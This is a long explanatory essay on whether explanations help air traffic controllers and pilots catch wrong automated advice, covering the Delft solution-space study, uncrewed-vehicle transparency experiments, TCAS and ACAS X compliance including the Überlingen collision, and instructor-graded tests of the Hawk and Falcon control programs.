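Suppose a tool makes 100 proposals, and 20 of them are unsuitable because the software has no weather data and sends aircraft towards storms. Controllers who don't know this accept 90% of both kinds, or 72 suitable proposals and 18 unsuitable ones. The designers then add a note that the software has ignored the weather. Controllers now accept 76 of the 80 suitable proposals and only 4 of the 20 unsuitable ones. The acceptance rate falls from 90% to 80%, but correct decisions rise from 74 to 92.

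The numbers are invented, but they show why a justified rejection can mean that the explanation worked. A designer who looked only at acceptance would remove the note. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats rejection as an ordinary part of a controller's work. It lists accepting the AI's recommendation, modifying it, overriding the AI, and checking with a pilot or supervisor.

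Acceptance can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of an explanation. In MUFASA, controllers accepted advice 18 percentage points more often when it replayed their own solution instead of a colleague's, though neither was explained. Researchers therefore have to find out why controllers accepted or rejected the advice. They could ask about each cause discussed above before the controller sees how the conflict turns out.

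| Possible cause | What it tends to produce | A question that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different safety margin | Rejection or a changed turn | How much distance did you want? |
| Professional standards | Rejection | What would a good colleague have done? |
| Fear of losing the thread | Rejection | What would you have had to keep watching? |
| Distrust of the source | Rejection | Would you have taken this advice from a colleague? |
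| Time pressure | Acceptance without checking | What did you check first? |
| Deference | Acceptance without a reason | What would have made you refuse? |
| Faith in the experimenter | Acceptance without checking | Did you think the advice could be wrong? |

These answers are still self-reports, so researchers would also need to test whether the controller can state the system's reason, and score this understanding separately from acceptance.

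Even if every controller understands a tool, it can't shorten routes or reduce workload if they never issue its instructions. Westin points out that controllers have rejected several such aids over the past decades. Acceptance is therefore worth measuring, but as evidence about use rather than understanding. Turning down individual proposals is also different from abandoning the tool, and Westin notes that research had not established a link between the two.

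Measuring understanding separately from acceptance would also help designers get controllers to use the software more. If controllers can state the software's reason and still reject its turns, a better explanation is unlikely to change their minds, but a wider safety margin might. If they reject the turns because they don't understand the reason, widening the margin could make every flight longer without solving the problem.

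Westin and colleagues also suggest that, to encourage use, a new tool could begin by copying each controller's own style, then move gradually towards more efficient solutions as the controller comes to trust it. This might work, since controllers probably resist unfamiliar advice most at the start. But Westin warns that personalised advice can win acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. Controllers who are used to advice that matches their own style might keep accepting it after the software starts choosing solutions for other reasons.

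## Can operators use the reasons to catch wrong advice?

Operators can sometimes use the reasons on a display to discover that advice is wrong. People who see more of a system's reasoning accept more of its correct advice, but they usually don't reject more of its wrong advice. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors. Because the researchers knew which advice was wrong, they could measure the accuracy of reliance, meaning how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

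### How a position error opens a false gap

In their 2017 experiment, Borst and colleagues tested whether people could catch advice based on faulty data. Their display plotted each aircraft at its radar position but built the solution space diagram from the positions the aircraft broadcast. Field studies had found differences of up to 7.5 nm between the two positions, which is 56 seconds of flight at 480 knots. These differences arose mostly because broadcasts arrived late or not at all, leaving the broadcast position behind the aircraft.

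Suppose this happens to the eastbound aircraft in the right-angle conflict. The error passes through the diagram in four steps:

1. Radar correctly shows the eastbound aircraft 40 nm from the crossing. Its broadcast puts it 47.5 nm away.
2. The diagram's triangle points towards the broadcast position, about 50 degrees left of north. It should point 45 degrees left.
3. At 480 knots, the correct triangle would cover every heading within about 10 degrees of north. The misplaced one covers the headings from about half a degree left to 19 degrees left.
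4. Every heading from north to 10 degrees right now looks free, although all of them lead to a conflict. This is the false gap.

If the software advised a 5-degree right turn, perhaps to avoid a third aircraft, it would predict a miss distance of 8.0 nm, but the real distance would be 2.5 nm. Even with no turn, the software would predict 5.3 nm for two aircraft that are about to collide.

An operator can catch this error by noticing that the triangle doesn't point at the aircraft on the radar screen, but not by checking the predicted miss distance, which comes from the same faulty data. In the example, the triangle is about 5 degrees off at first and 8 degrees off two minutes later. Borst and colleagues calculate that nobody would notice the mismatch by eye beyond 50 nm. In busy traffic the triangles also overlap, so the operator first has to work out which triangle belongs to which aircraft.

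### Sixteen people and 96 wrong advisories

The participants were nine master's students, four doctoral students and three professors at Delft University of Technology. None had worked as a controller, but all had used the diagram in earlier experiments. They supervised about 11 aircraft at a single altitude, with the simulator running at three times normal speed. Each advisory stayed open for 30 seconds, after which the software would carry it out unless the participant had rejected it. Participants answered every advisory in time.

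Each participant completed four measured runs, with simple or complex traffic and with or without a fault. In each fault run, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged by 7.5 nm, which made three of the four advisories wrong. Each participant therefore faced six wrong advisories, or 96 across the group. The researchers had warned participants that position errors could occur and had shown them two in training.

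Half of the participants could click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The other half had to match them by eye. These links helped people check the data behind the advice, but did not explain why the software preferred one safe solution to another. No such reason existed, because the researchers had scripted the advice.

Participants often accepted the wrong advice. Those with links rejected more of it than the other group did, but the difference was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they accepted right advice.

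The researchers also asked participants to think aloud. They counted a fault as diagnosed if someone identified the aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar. In complex traffic, the group with links diagnosed the fault significantly more often (p = .046). That p-value would fit seven of the eight people with links and three of the eight without. The difference was not significant in simple traffic. The complex-traffic result barely reached the usual threshold and was one of many comparisons, so it needs repeating with more people.

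### Why acceptance misled the researchers

The simulator let participants steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory. Ten of the sixteen wanted to control as much of the traffic as they could, so they used the buttons to get past the advice and steer the aircraft themselves. Some may have pressed "accept" simply because it was the upper button. A participant who diagnosed the fault, accepted the wrong advisory and then flew a different solution would therefore still be counted as missing the error.

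This can't explain every case in which someone accepted wrong advice. Three people rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advice, and all three were among the ten who sought control. One of the six who used the system as the researchers intended accepted every wrong advisory.

Partial understanding also led some participants to accept the wrong advice. They noticed a mismatch but thought the aircraft was displaced to one side of its track. That would have made the triangle too wide or too narrow, so they judged the advice inefficient rather than unsafe. After accepting it, they adjusted the turn and later had to make further corrections because of the real fault.

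How people used the links may have mattered as much as having them. The quickest method was to click on the triangles near the advised heading and see which aircraft lit up. The researchers deliberately didn't teach this method, and only three people worked it out. Two of them were among the people who rejected most of the wrong advice. Three people are too few to prove that the method made the difference, but it would be easy to teach.

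In the simple fault run, participants who had the links also opened more diagrams (p = .035) and took longer to respond (p = .046). Borst and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the links showed participants more possible solutions, which gave them more reasons to disagree with the recommended one.

### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run a series of larger experiments on a simpler decision. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The importance of each factor changes from mission to mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, alter the vehicles' scores on these factors. Each mission has one better choice, and a software adviser recommends one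 of the two vehicles.

The adviser makes mistakes by overlooking a condition or miscalculating its effect. With low transparency, participants see little more than how much weight the adviser gives each factor, while high transparency also shows them its calculations. If the adviser has overlooked rain, the rain symbol is missing from the chart, and an attentive participant can find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. Some errors are too small to change the recommendation, so participants can't assume the advice is wrong whenever they spot one.

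Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, with an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, students accepted more of the right advice (p < .001), decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

The title is still accurate, because of how the researchers measured accuracy. They used a statistic called sensitivity, which rises when people separate right advice from wrong advice more clearly:

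*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose people accept 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. Their sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. If they start accepting 90% of right advice and still accept 30% of wrong advice, it rises to 1.81. Their decisions are better overall, but they catch no more errors than before. If the operator is meant to be a safeguard, the share of wrong advice accepted matters more than sensitivity.

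*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in two later experiments. The table compares high with low transparency.

| Experiment | Students | Advice that was right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 | 75% | More | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, experiment 1 | 73 | 80% | 92%, up from 88% | No significant change |
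| Tatasciore and colleagues, experiment 2 | 88 | 80% | More | No significant change |

Sensitivity did not improve significantly in either of the 2025 experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined six of the group's experiments and found that high transparency improved sensitivity, speed, workload and trust. Sensitivity improved because participants accepted more correct advice, and they also became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general.

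Individual experiments differ on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), high transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the adviser was often wrong, but not when it was highly reliable. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice.

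One plausible explanation is that people check less when they expect the advice to be right, however much the screen shows them. That would be a problem in air traffic control, where controllers would expect good advice because no tool could enter service if a quarter of its advice were wrong. People may also differ in how well they can use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that this depends on how well they can keep their attention on what matters.

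### Is it the information or the recommendation?

A recommendation may discourage people from examining the reasons for it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by having 142 students complete 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. A third of the students saw no extra information, a third saw the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third saw both the scores and how the system had calculated them.

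With recommendations, students who saw extra information chose the right vehicle in 91% of missions, significantly more than those who saw none (p = .01). The information made no significant difference without recommendations. However, the two effects did not differ significantly from each other, so these results do not establish that reasons help only when they come with advice.

Students with extra information did catch some of the system's errors. The system recommended the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions, so a student who accepted all of its advice would have scored 82.5%. To score 91%, students with extra information had to reject nearly half of the wrong advice, even if they accepted all of the right advice.

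After each choice, these students also had to say whether the system's information had been accurate. They were right 93% of the time with recommendations and 94% without. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = .04), so a recommendation may make people check slightly less carefully. Someone who always answered "accurate" would have been right only about two-thirds of the time. The students could therefore find faults in a displayed calculation when they knew they would be asked about its accuracy, but nobody asks operators this at work.

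When students were given recommendations, those who saw extra information took longer to make correct decisions than those who didn't. But those who saw the full calculation were faster than those who saw only the final scores, probably because simple symbols showed them where each score came from.

### Letting people choose how much to see

Many controllers want explanations only on request. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a version of this by letting students switch to high transparency whenever they liked, expecting that people who had asked for information would study it more carefully.

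Students asked for it in 39% of missions in experiment 1 and 43% in experiment 2, although asking caused no delay. In experiment 2, 21 of the 88 students never asked. Having the choice did not improve their decisions compared with either fixed level.

In experiment 1, students rated each mission's difficulty before they saw the advice. Missions for which they then chose high transparency had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Difficulty is a sensible reason to ask for an explanation but a poor guide to when the advice is wrong, because an adviser can also overlook something in a mission that looks easy. A controller deciding when to press a "Why?" button would face the same problem.

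The system could instead warn people when its advice is more likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, half of the students saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no confidence level. High transparency helped them tell right advice from wrong, but it didn't help significantly more when the adviser was only somewhat confident. So there was no sign that the warning led them to make better use of the reasons.

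### Ship navigators

The best evidence from professionals comes from ship navigation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The system is meant for ships that sail without direct human control, while a person supervises and takes over if necessary.

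The researchers varied how complex the traffic was and how much of the system's reasoning the display showed. They had based the displays on observations and interviews with 11 navigators, and refined them in workshops with five. They measured situation awareness, which is how well people perceive what is around them, understand it and predict what will happen next.

In the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. It helped the navigators understand complex traffic in particular, though van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using it when time is short. The workload result eases the concern Jose and colleagues raised about extra mental effort.

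Better situation awareness should make it easier to catch a bad manoeuvre. A navigator who knows that the system has missed a fishing boat can see why its planned turn is unsafe. But a navigator can understand the traffic perfectly and still let a poor manoeuvre go ahead, as many of the students did with wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which also concerns a collision-avoidance aid for ships, cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency made people and automation more accurate as a team and also made people depend on the automation more.

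### Why scored decisions can show what ratings miss

In the ARTIMATION and MAHALO experiments, explanations made no clear difference to how well controllers said they understood the advice. The uncrewed-vehicle experiments found clear benefits, perhaps partly because of how the researchers measured them.

If the task is hard enough, decisions with right answers leave more room for improvement than ratings that are already near the top of the scale. The students in the 2024 experiment also made 200 decisions each, enough to detect even a small benefit, whereas participants in ARTIMATION rated each display after only a few conflicts.

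Training also differed. The students watched a presentation of about 20 minutes, practised 20 missions without help, and then learned how to read the display. ARTIMATION gave participants one warm-up conflict per display. Even after their training, the students kept improving during the experiment. In experiment 2 of the 2025 study, high transparency made no difference to sensitivity among students who used it in the first block of missions, but it gave a clear advantage in the last block (p = .03). If the experiment had ended after the first block, it would have shown no benefit from the display.

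The vehicle task was also unusually well suited to explanation, because the display showed the calculation that produced the recommendation and participants could check each step against the map. ARTIMATION's displays left out how the algorithm weighed its criteria, so nobody could have checked that step.

Scoring decisions has weaknesses too. The students learned after every mission whether they and the adviser had been right, which could have taught them to recognize its mistakes. Controllers seldom get such feedback, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A high score also doesn't prove that people understood the reason for a recommendation. Students who ignored the adviser and did the sums themselves could have rejected wrong advice without knowing why it was wrong.

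### Would professional controllers do better?

Experience should help controllers catch some errors without any explanation. In the false-gap example, both aircraft are 40 nm from the crossing on the radar screen and fly at the same speed. Most controllers would know that a 5-degree turn is too small, whatever the diagram showed, but a student who relied on the diagram might not.

Experience could also make controllers less likely to catch wrong advice. Those who have used a tool for years and rarely seen it fail have less reason to check it than students who know that one recommendation in four or five is wrong. Controllers also have other traffic to handle, while the students had only one decision to make at a time. The Delft participants probably knew the solution space diagram better than most controllers do, so controllers would need training before they could use it to find faults.

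Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to four experiments with experts in more realistic tasks, which they say generally found better performance with transparency. One is the study of ship navigators. Another appears to be the NASA experiment on choosing where to land, which measured pilots' trust and agreement but not whether they caught bad recommendations. A third, reported by Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, took place in nuclear power plant control. They found that transparency could help when automation controls individual components, but warn against assuming the same for automation that acts more like an agent. Software that chooses a solution to a traffic conflict is closer to the second kind.

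In one experiment, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence level were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting that advice, without knowing the reasons for it.

Neither MAHALO nor the Delft experiment tested whether controllers can catch wrong conflict advice from a learned system. MAHALO used working controllers, and a neural network produced some of the advice, but the researchers did not score responses as right or wrong. The Delft experiment included deliberate errors, but its participants were not controllers and its advice came from a script. A learned system would also be harder to check than either the diagram or the vehicle adviser. Its mistakes may not appear on the screen as a missing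 symbol or a misplaced triangle, and an explanation that only estimates what the network did could look sound even when the advice is wrong.

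## Can advice be followed safely without being understood?

Pilots can safely follow advice without knowing the reason for it, at least when two aircraft are seconds from colliding. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that instructs the crew to climb or descend without giving a reason, and the rules require the crew to obey. This raises the question of why a controller should need a reason when an automated system advises a 15-degree turn.

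### An instruction without a reason

TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) works independently of air traffic control as the last protection against collision. It first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "descend, descend". *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a study of the system's successor, puts these advisories at about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

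The basic method, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe it, has three steps:

1. TCAS extends both flight paths at constant velocity. If the closest approach is too soon and too near, it prepares an advisory.
2. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation.
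3. It then picks the weakest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation.

These steps could supply a decent explanation, such as "down gives more room than up, and 1,500 feet a minute is enough". The pilot doesn't get one, and would have little time to read it. Suppose the right-angle conflict is unresolved and the aircraft are 25 seconds from colliding. A pilot who reacts in five seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute gains about 460 feet. Thinking for five more seconds would reduce that to about 335 feet.

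If the other aircraft descends equally fast, the separation doubles to about 920 feet, but if it also climbs, there is no separation. The two systems therefore coordinate. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address, an identification code, chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second system must then choose an instruction that takes its aircraft down. Its pilot may be descending partly because the other aircraft has a lower address, a reason nobody could work out from the traffic.

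Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and both crews respond. A controller may not know what TCAS has advised, so their instructions can undo its coordination between the two aircraft. Pilots must therefore follow the advisory even when it contradicts the controller, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from BAZL, Switzerland's aviation office. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from other aircraft.

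### The collision that hardened the rule

In 2002, the rule was less clear. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs what happened. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's advisory, killing all 71 people on board. The Boeing's crew had reported their descent to Zurich only 13 seconds before the collision.

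If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). The investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They also blamed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations and manuals of the time, and the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights.

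The Tupolev's crew needed to know that TCAS would be telling the other aircraft to descend, which made it dangerous to follow the controller's instruction to descend. Pilots can learn in training, before any conflict occurs, that TCAS sends the two aircraft in opposite directions. TCAS therefore depends on pilots understanding how the system works, but they don't have to understand why it chose a particular advisory, such as the Tupolev's climb.

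### How often pilots comply

Many pilots still don't follow advisories correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, using a year of European radar data. Method A compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the required one. Method B also allowed for the pilot's reaction time and a normal rate of acceleration. The table combines these results with the figures for opposite responses in SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

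| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, Method A | 38% | 55% |
| Correct, Method B | 55% | 54% |
| Right direction but too weak, Method B | 31% | 28% |
| Opposite direction, Method A | 34% | 17% |
| Opposite direction, Method B | 1% | 1% |

The international federations of pilots and controllers repeated the 34% figure in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, but Method A probably exaggerates the problem. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS advises a descent, a pilot who responds exactly as expected will only just have stopped the climb after 8 seconds. Method A counts that as a failure. Still, correct responses to advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 33% with either method.

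American pilots complied more often, though by a looser standard. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) analysed 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. It counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, and 56% did. When the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, only 29% complied.

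Neither radar study could show why pilots did not follow advisories, but a 2017 survey with 3,800 responses collected their reasons. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots' answers suggested that they failed to follow about 11% of advisories. That is far below the radar figures, perhaps because pilots who respond too weakly remember having complied. In 45% of the cases where pilots did not follow an advisory, they had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on their own eyes. In another 15%, the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground.

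Most of these pilots therefore understood the TCAS advisory but thought they knew the situation well enough to overrule it. Sometimes they were probably right. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet. American rules also let crews decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. But pilots can look at the wrong aircraft. Before an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the helicopter's crew confirmed that they could see the airliner. Investigators could not establish whether they had seen it or mistaken another aircraft for it, according to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026).

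Showing pilots more traffic information may not make them more likely to follow TCAS advisories. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in a simulator with busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, but a training programme was effective. The study didn't quite test the effect of giving pilots reasons, because a traffic display shows where the other aircraft is, not why TCAS chose a climb or a descent.

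### Choosing from a table of costs

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, makes individual advisories harder to explain. It replaces TCAS's rules with a large table that assigns a penalty to each possible instruction in each situation. For climbs and descents, five quantities define the situation: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

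Engineers calculate the costs in advance. They give a collision a large cost, and give smaller costs to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. Then they work backwards from the moment of a possible collision. At each earlier step, the cost of instruction *a* in situation *s* is

cost(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × lowest cost(*s′*).

The sum covers every situation *s′* that could follow, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities allow for pilots who respond slowly and for unexpected movements by the other aircraft.

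In flight, the system doesn't know the exact situation either, so it averages the costs over the likely ones. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Instruction | Cost if the other aircraft is slightly above (70% likely) | Cost if it is slightly below (30% likely) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Descend | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |

ACAS X would advise a descent. But if the other aircraft had already sent the message "do not descend", the system would add a large penalty to descending and advise a climb instead.

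A completely faithful explanation of the descent is that its cost, 4.4, was lower than the alternative's, 7.6, but that doesn't help a pilot. "Traffic probably above" would be more helpful, and true in this case. The same phrase would be misleading if the deciding factor were the other aircraft's message or the cost of reversing an earlier advisory. An engineer could recalculate the costs to see what mattered, but each cost already combines many possible futures, so there may be no single event that explains the choice.

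The table's choice can also look like a mistake. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height and there is still some time left, the best choice may be to give no advice until it is clearer which will end up above the other. A pilot watching the display could easily take the lack of advice for a fault.

Regulators accepted ACAS X because of evidence about how the whole system performs. Its developers built statistical models of encounters from nine months of American radar data, simulated large numbers of encounters, and spent 15 months adjusting the system. They also flew 279 scripted encounters and then tried the version for airliners on ordinary flights for nine months. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every advisory they issue, so researchers can keep looking for problems after the systems enter service.

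### Does the same argument work for controllers?

Several features of collision avoidance make it reasonable to obey an instruction without being given the reason for it. Few of them apply to advice that a controller receives several minutes before a predicted conflict.

| Condition | TCAS and ACAS X | Advice to a controller |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Prevent a collision within the next minute | Keep aircraft apart, but also save distance, limit workload and suit the next sector |
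| Extensive testing | Possible, because most encounters involve two aircraft | Harder, because one manoeuvre can affect a whole sector |
| Coordinated instructions | The systems agree on opposite directions | The controller may carry out only part of a plan |
| Trained response | Follow the advisory | Accept, adjust or reject |
| No time to deliberate | Usually well under a minute | Usually a few minutes |

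Whether advice can be followed safely without being understood depends most on how narrow the task is. Two crews about to collide both want to avoid the collision, and nearly any other aim can wait. A controller, however, may have good reasons to reject a safe turn, such as a storm that the software doesn't know about. Requiring controllers to obey would prevent them from using that knowledge.

Coordination is also simpler when the only choice is up or down. Katz and colleagues explain that aircraft should turn in the same direction when they meet head-on and in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other. The best combination is less clear when their tracks cross. In the right-angle conflict, for instance, two turns that are each safe alone can cause a collision together.

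Time pressure varies. In that conflict, the 15-degree turn has to begin within about 97 seconds, so a busy controller might reasonably issue it after checking only that it is safe. That check doesn't require knowing why the software chose a left turn over a right one. But the controller has to actually make the check, and controllers sometimes accept advice they disagree with. TCAS would still be there as a backup if the turn was wrong, but a controller who approves everything adds no protection.

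### Testing software like a trainee controller

Controllers don't explain every instruction to their colleagues either. They earn trust by passing examinations, and software could do the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tried this with a test from the five-month Basic course for new trainees at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. They tested Hawk and Falcon, the two programs that controllers had found instructive and confusing in the study by Procter and colleagues.

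Each program directed traffic in three simulated half-hour exercises that the researchers had held back during development. A NATS instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded the program on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors. A certified assessor then judged all the reports together. A program failed if it was unsatisfactory in any one area, as a human trainee would. The researchers left out communication and human factors, and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the test was narrower than the one people take.

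| Program and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither program passed, even though the assessor reported no loss of separation for either. The course requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means that aircraft must stay apart even if nobody issues another instruction. For example, a program might let one aircraft climb through another's level because it predicts that the second will be gone by then. The two stay apart if the prediction is right, but the plan fails if the second aircraft is slower than predicted. The assessor noted six failures of this general kind by Hawk,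 plus one unsafe instruction, none of which would appear in a count of separation losses.

At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by software. Their scores were fairly consistent, with an agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and were about as consistent for software as for trainees.

Developers can also use this kind of assessment to improve a program, as they did with Hawk. In January, the assessor criticised Hawk for letting aircraft miss their agreed exit levels and for planning only a short way ahead. The developers changed its rules, and by August every aircraft reached its level. However, the grades depend partly on how understandable a program is. Carvell and colleagues think Hawk scored better than Falcon on controlling partly because instructors recognised its techniques.

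### What a good test record can miss

Three good runs provide little evidence about rare failures. A program with a 50% chance of a serious error in each run would complete all three without one about one time in eight. To be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a thousand, assessors would need about 3,000 runs without a serious error, or 1,500 hours of traffic. No instructor could watch that much, so Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' judgements into measures that a computer can apply.

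Human trainees also take only a few final exercises, but examiners know roughly how people learn. A trainee who handles three different half-hour exercises well has probably grasped the principles, and will do more training before working alone. Software may have learned something narrower that happens to work in those exercises, and could then fail when the traffic changes in a way that would not trouble a person.

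Even a well-tested system can meet conditions that its designers didn't allow for. TCAS came into wide use in the 1990s, and as traffic grew denser, it began to issue too many unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues think TCAS worked as intended in the Washington collision, which killed 67 people. But the official investigation found that limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft contributed to the collision, WTOP News reports. Both can be true, because a system can work as intended and still be inadequate for the situation.

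People who favour testing can reply that explanations don't reliably catch such failures either. In the Delft experiment, the faulty position data distorted the display as well as the advice. In most of the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, showing people the adviser's reasoning did not lead them to reject more of its wrong advice. Testers can feed a system bad data on purpose, or use adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm searches for the most likely ways the system could fail. They can also prove some properties mathematically. Researchers have compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks, and verification software can check, for example, that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other one is below.

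This reply is convincing for failures that someone has thought to look for. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and a stress test covers only situations its simulator can produce. Outside those limits, someone has to notice that the system no longer fits the traffic, and a controller who knows what the system takes into account is better able to do that. Under EASA's guidance, controllers should also be able to use an explanation to judge a decision, which a test record alone wouldn't let them do.

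An explanation does not make advice safe either. Kent and colleagues point out that rule-based programs are easy to follow but often assume that a standard manoeuvre will work, without simulating what happens afterwards. They designed Agent Mallard to be easy to follow and to simulate the results of its manoeuvres. Carvell and colleagues intend to assess it in the same way as Hawk and Falcon once it is ready.

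The most useful explanation for controllers may therefore be about what the testing did not cover. In the right-angle conflict, a controller could reasonably issue the left turn without knowing why the software preferred it to the right, if the software had a long record in similar traffic and a separate check confirmed the miss distance. But the controller would need to know that the software has no weather data, because testing in clear skies, however extensive, would not make it safe to follow the advice into a storm.
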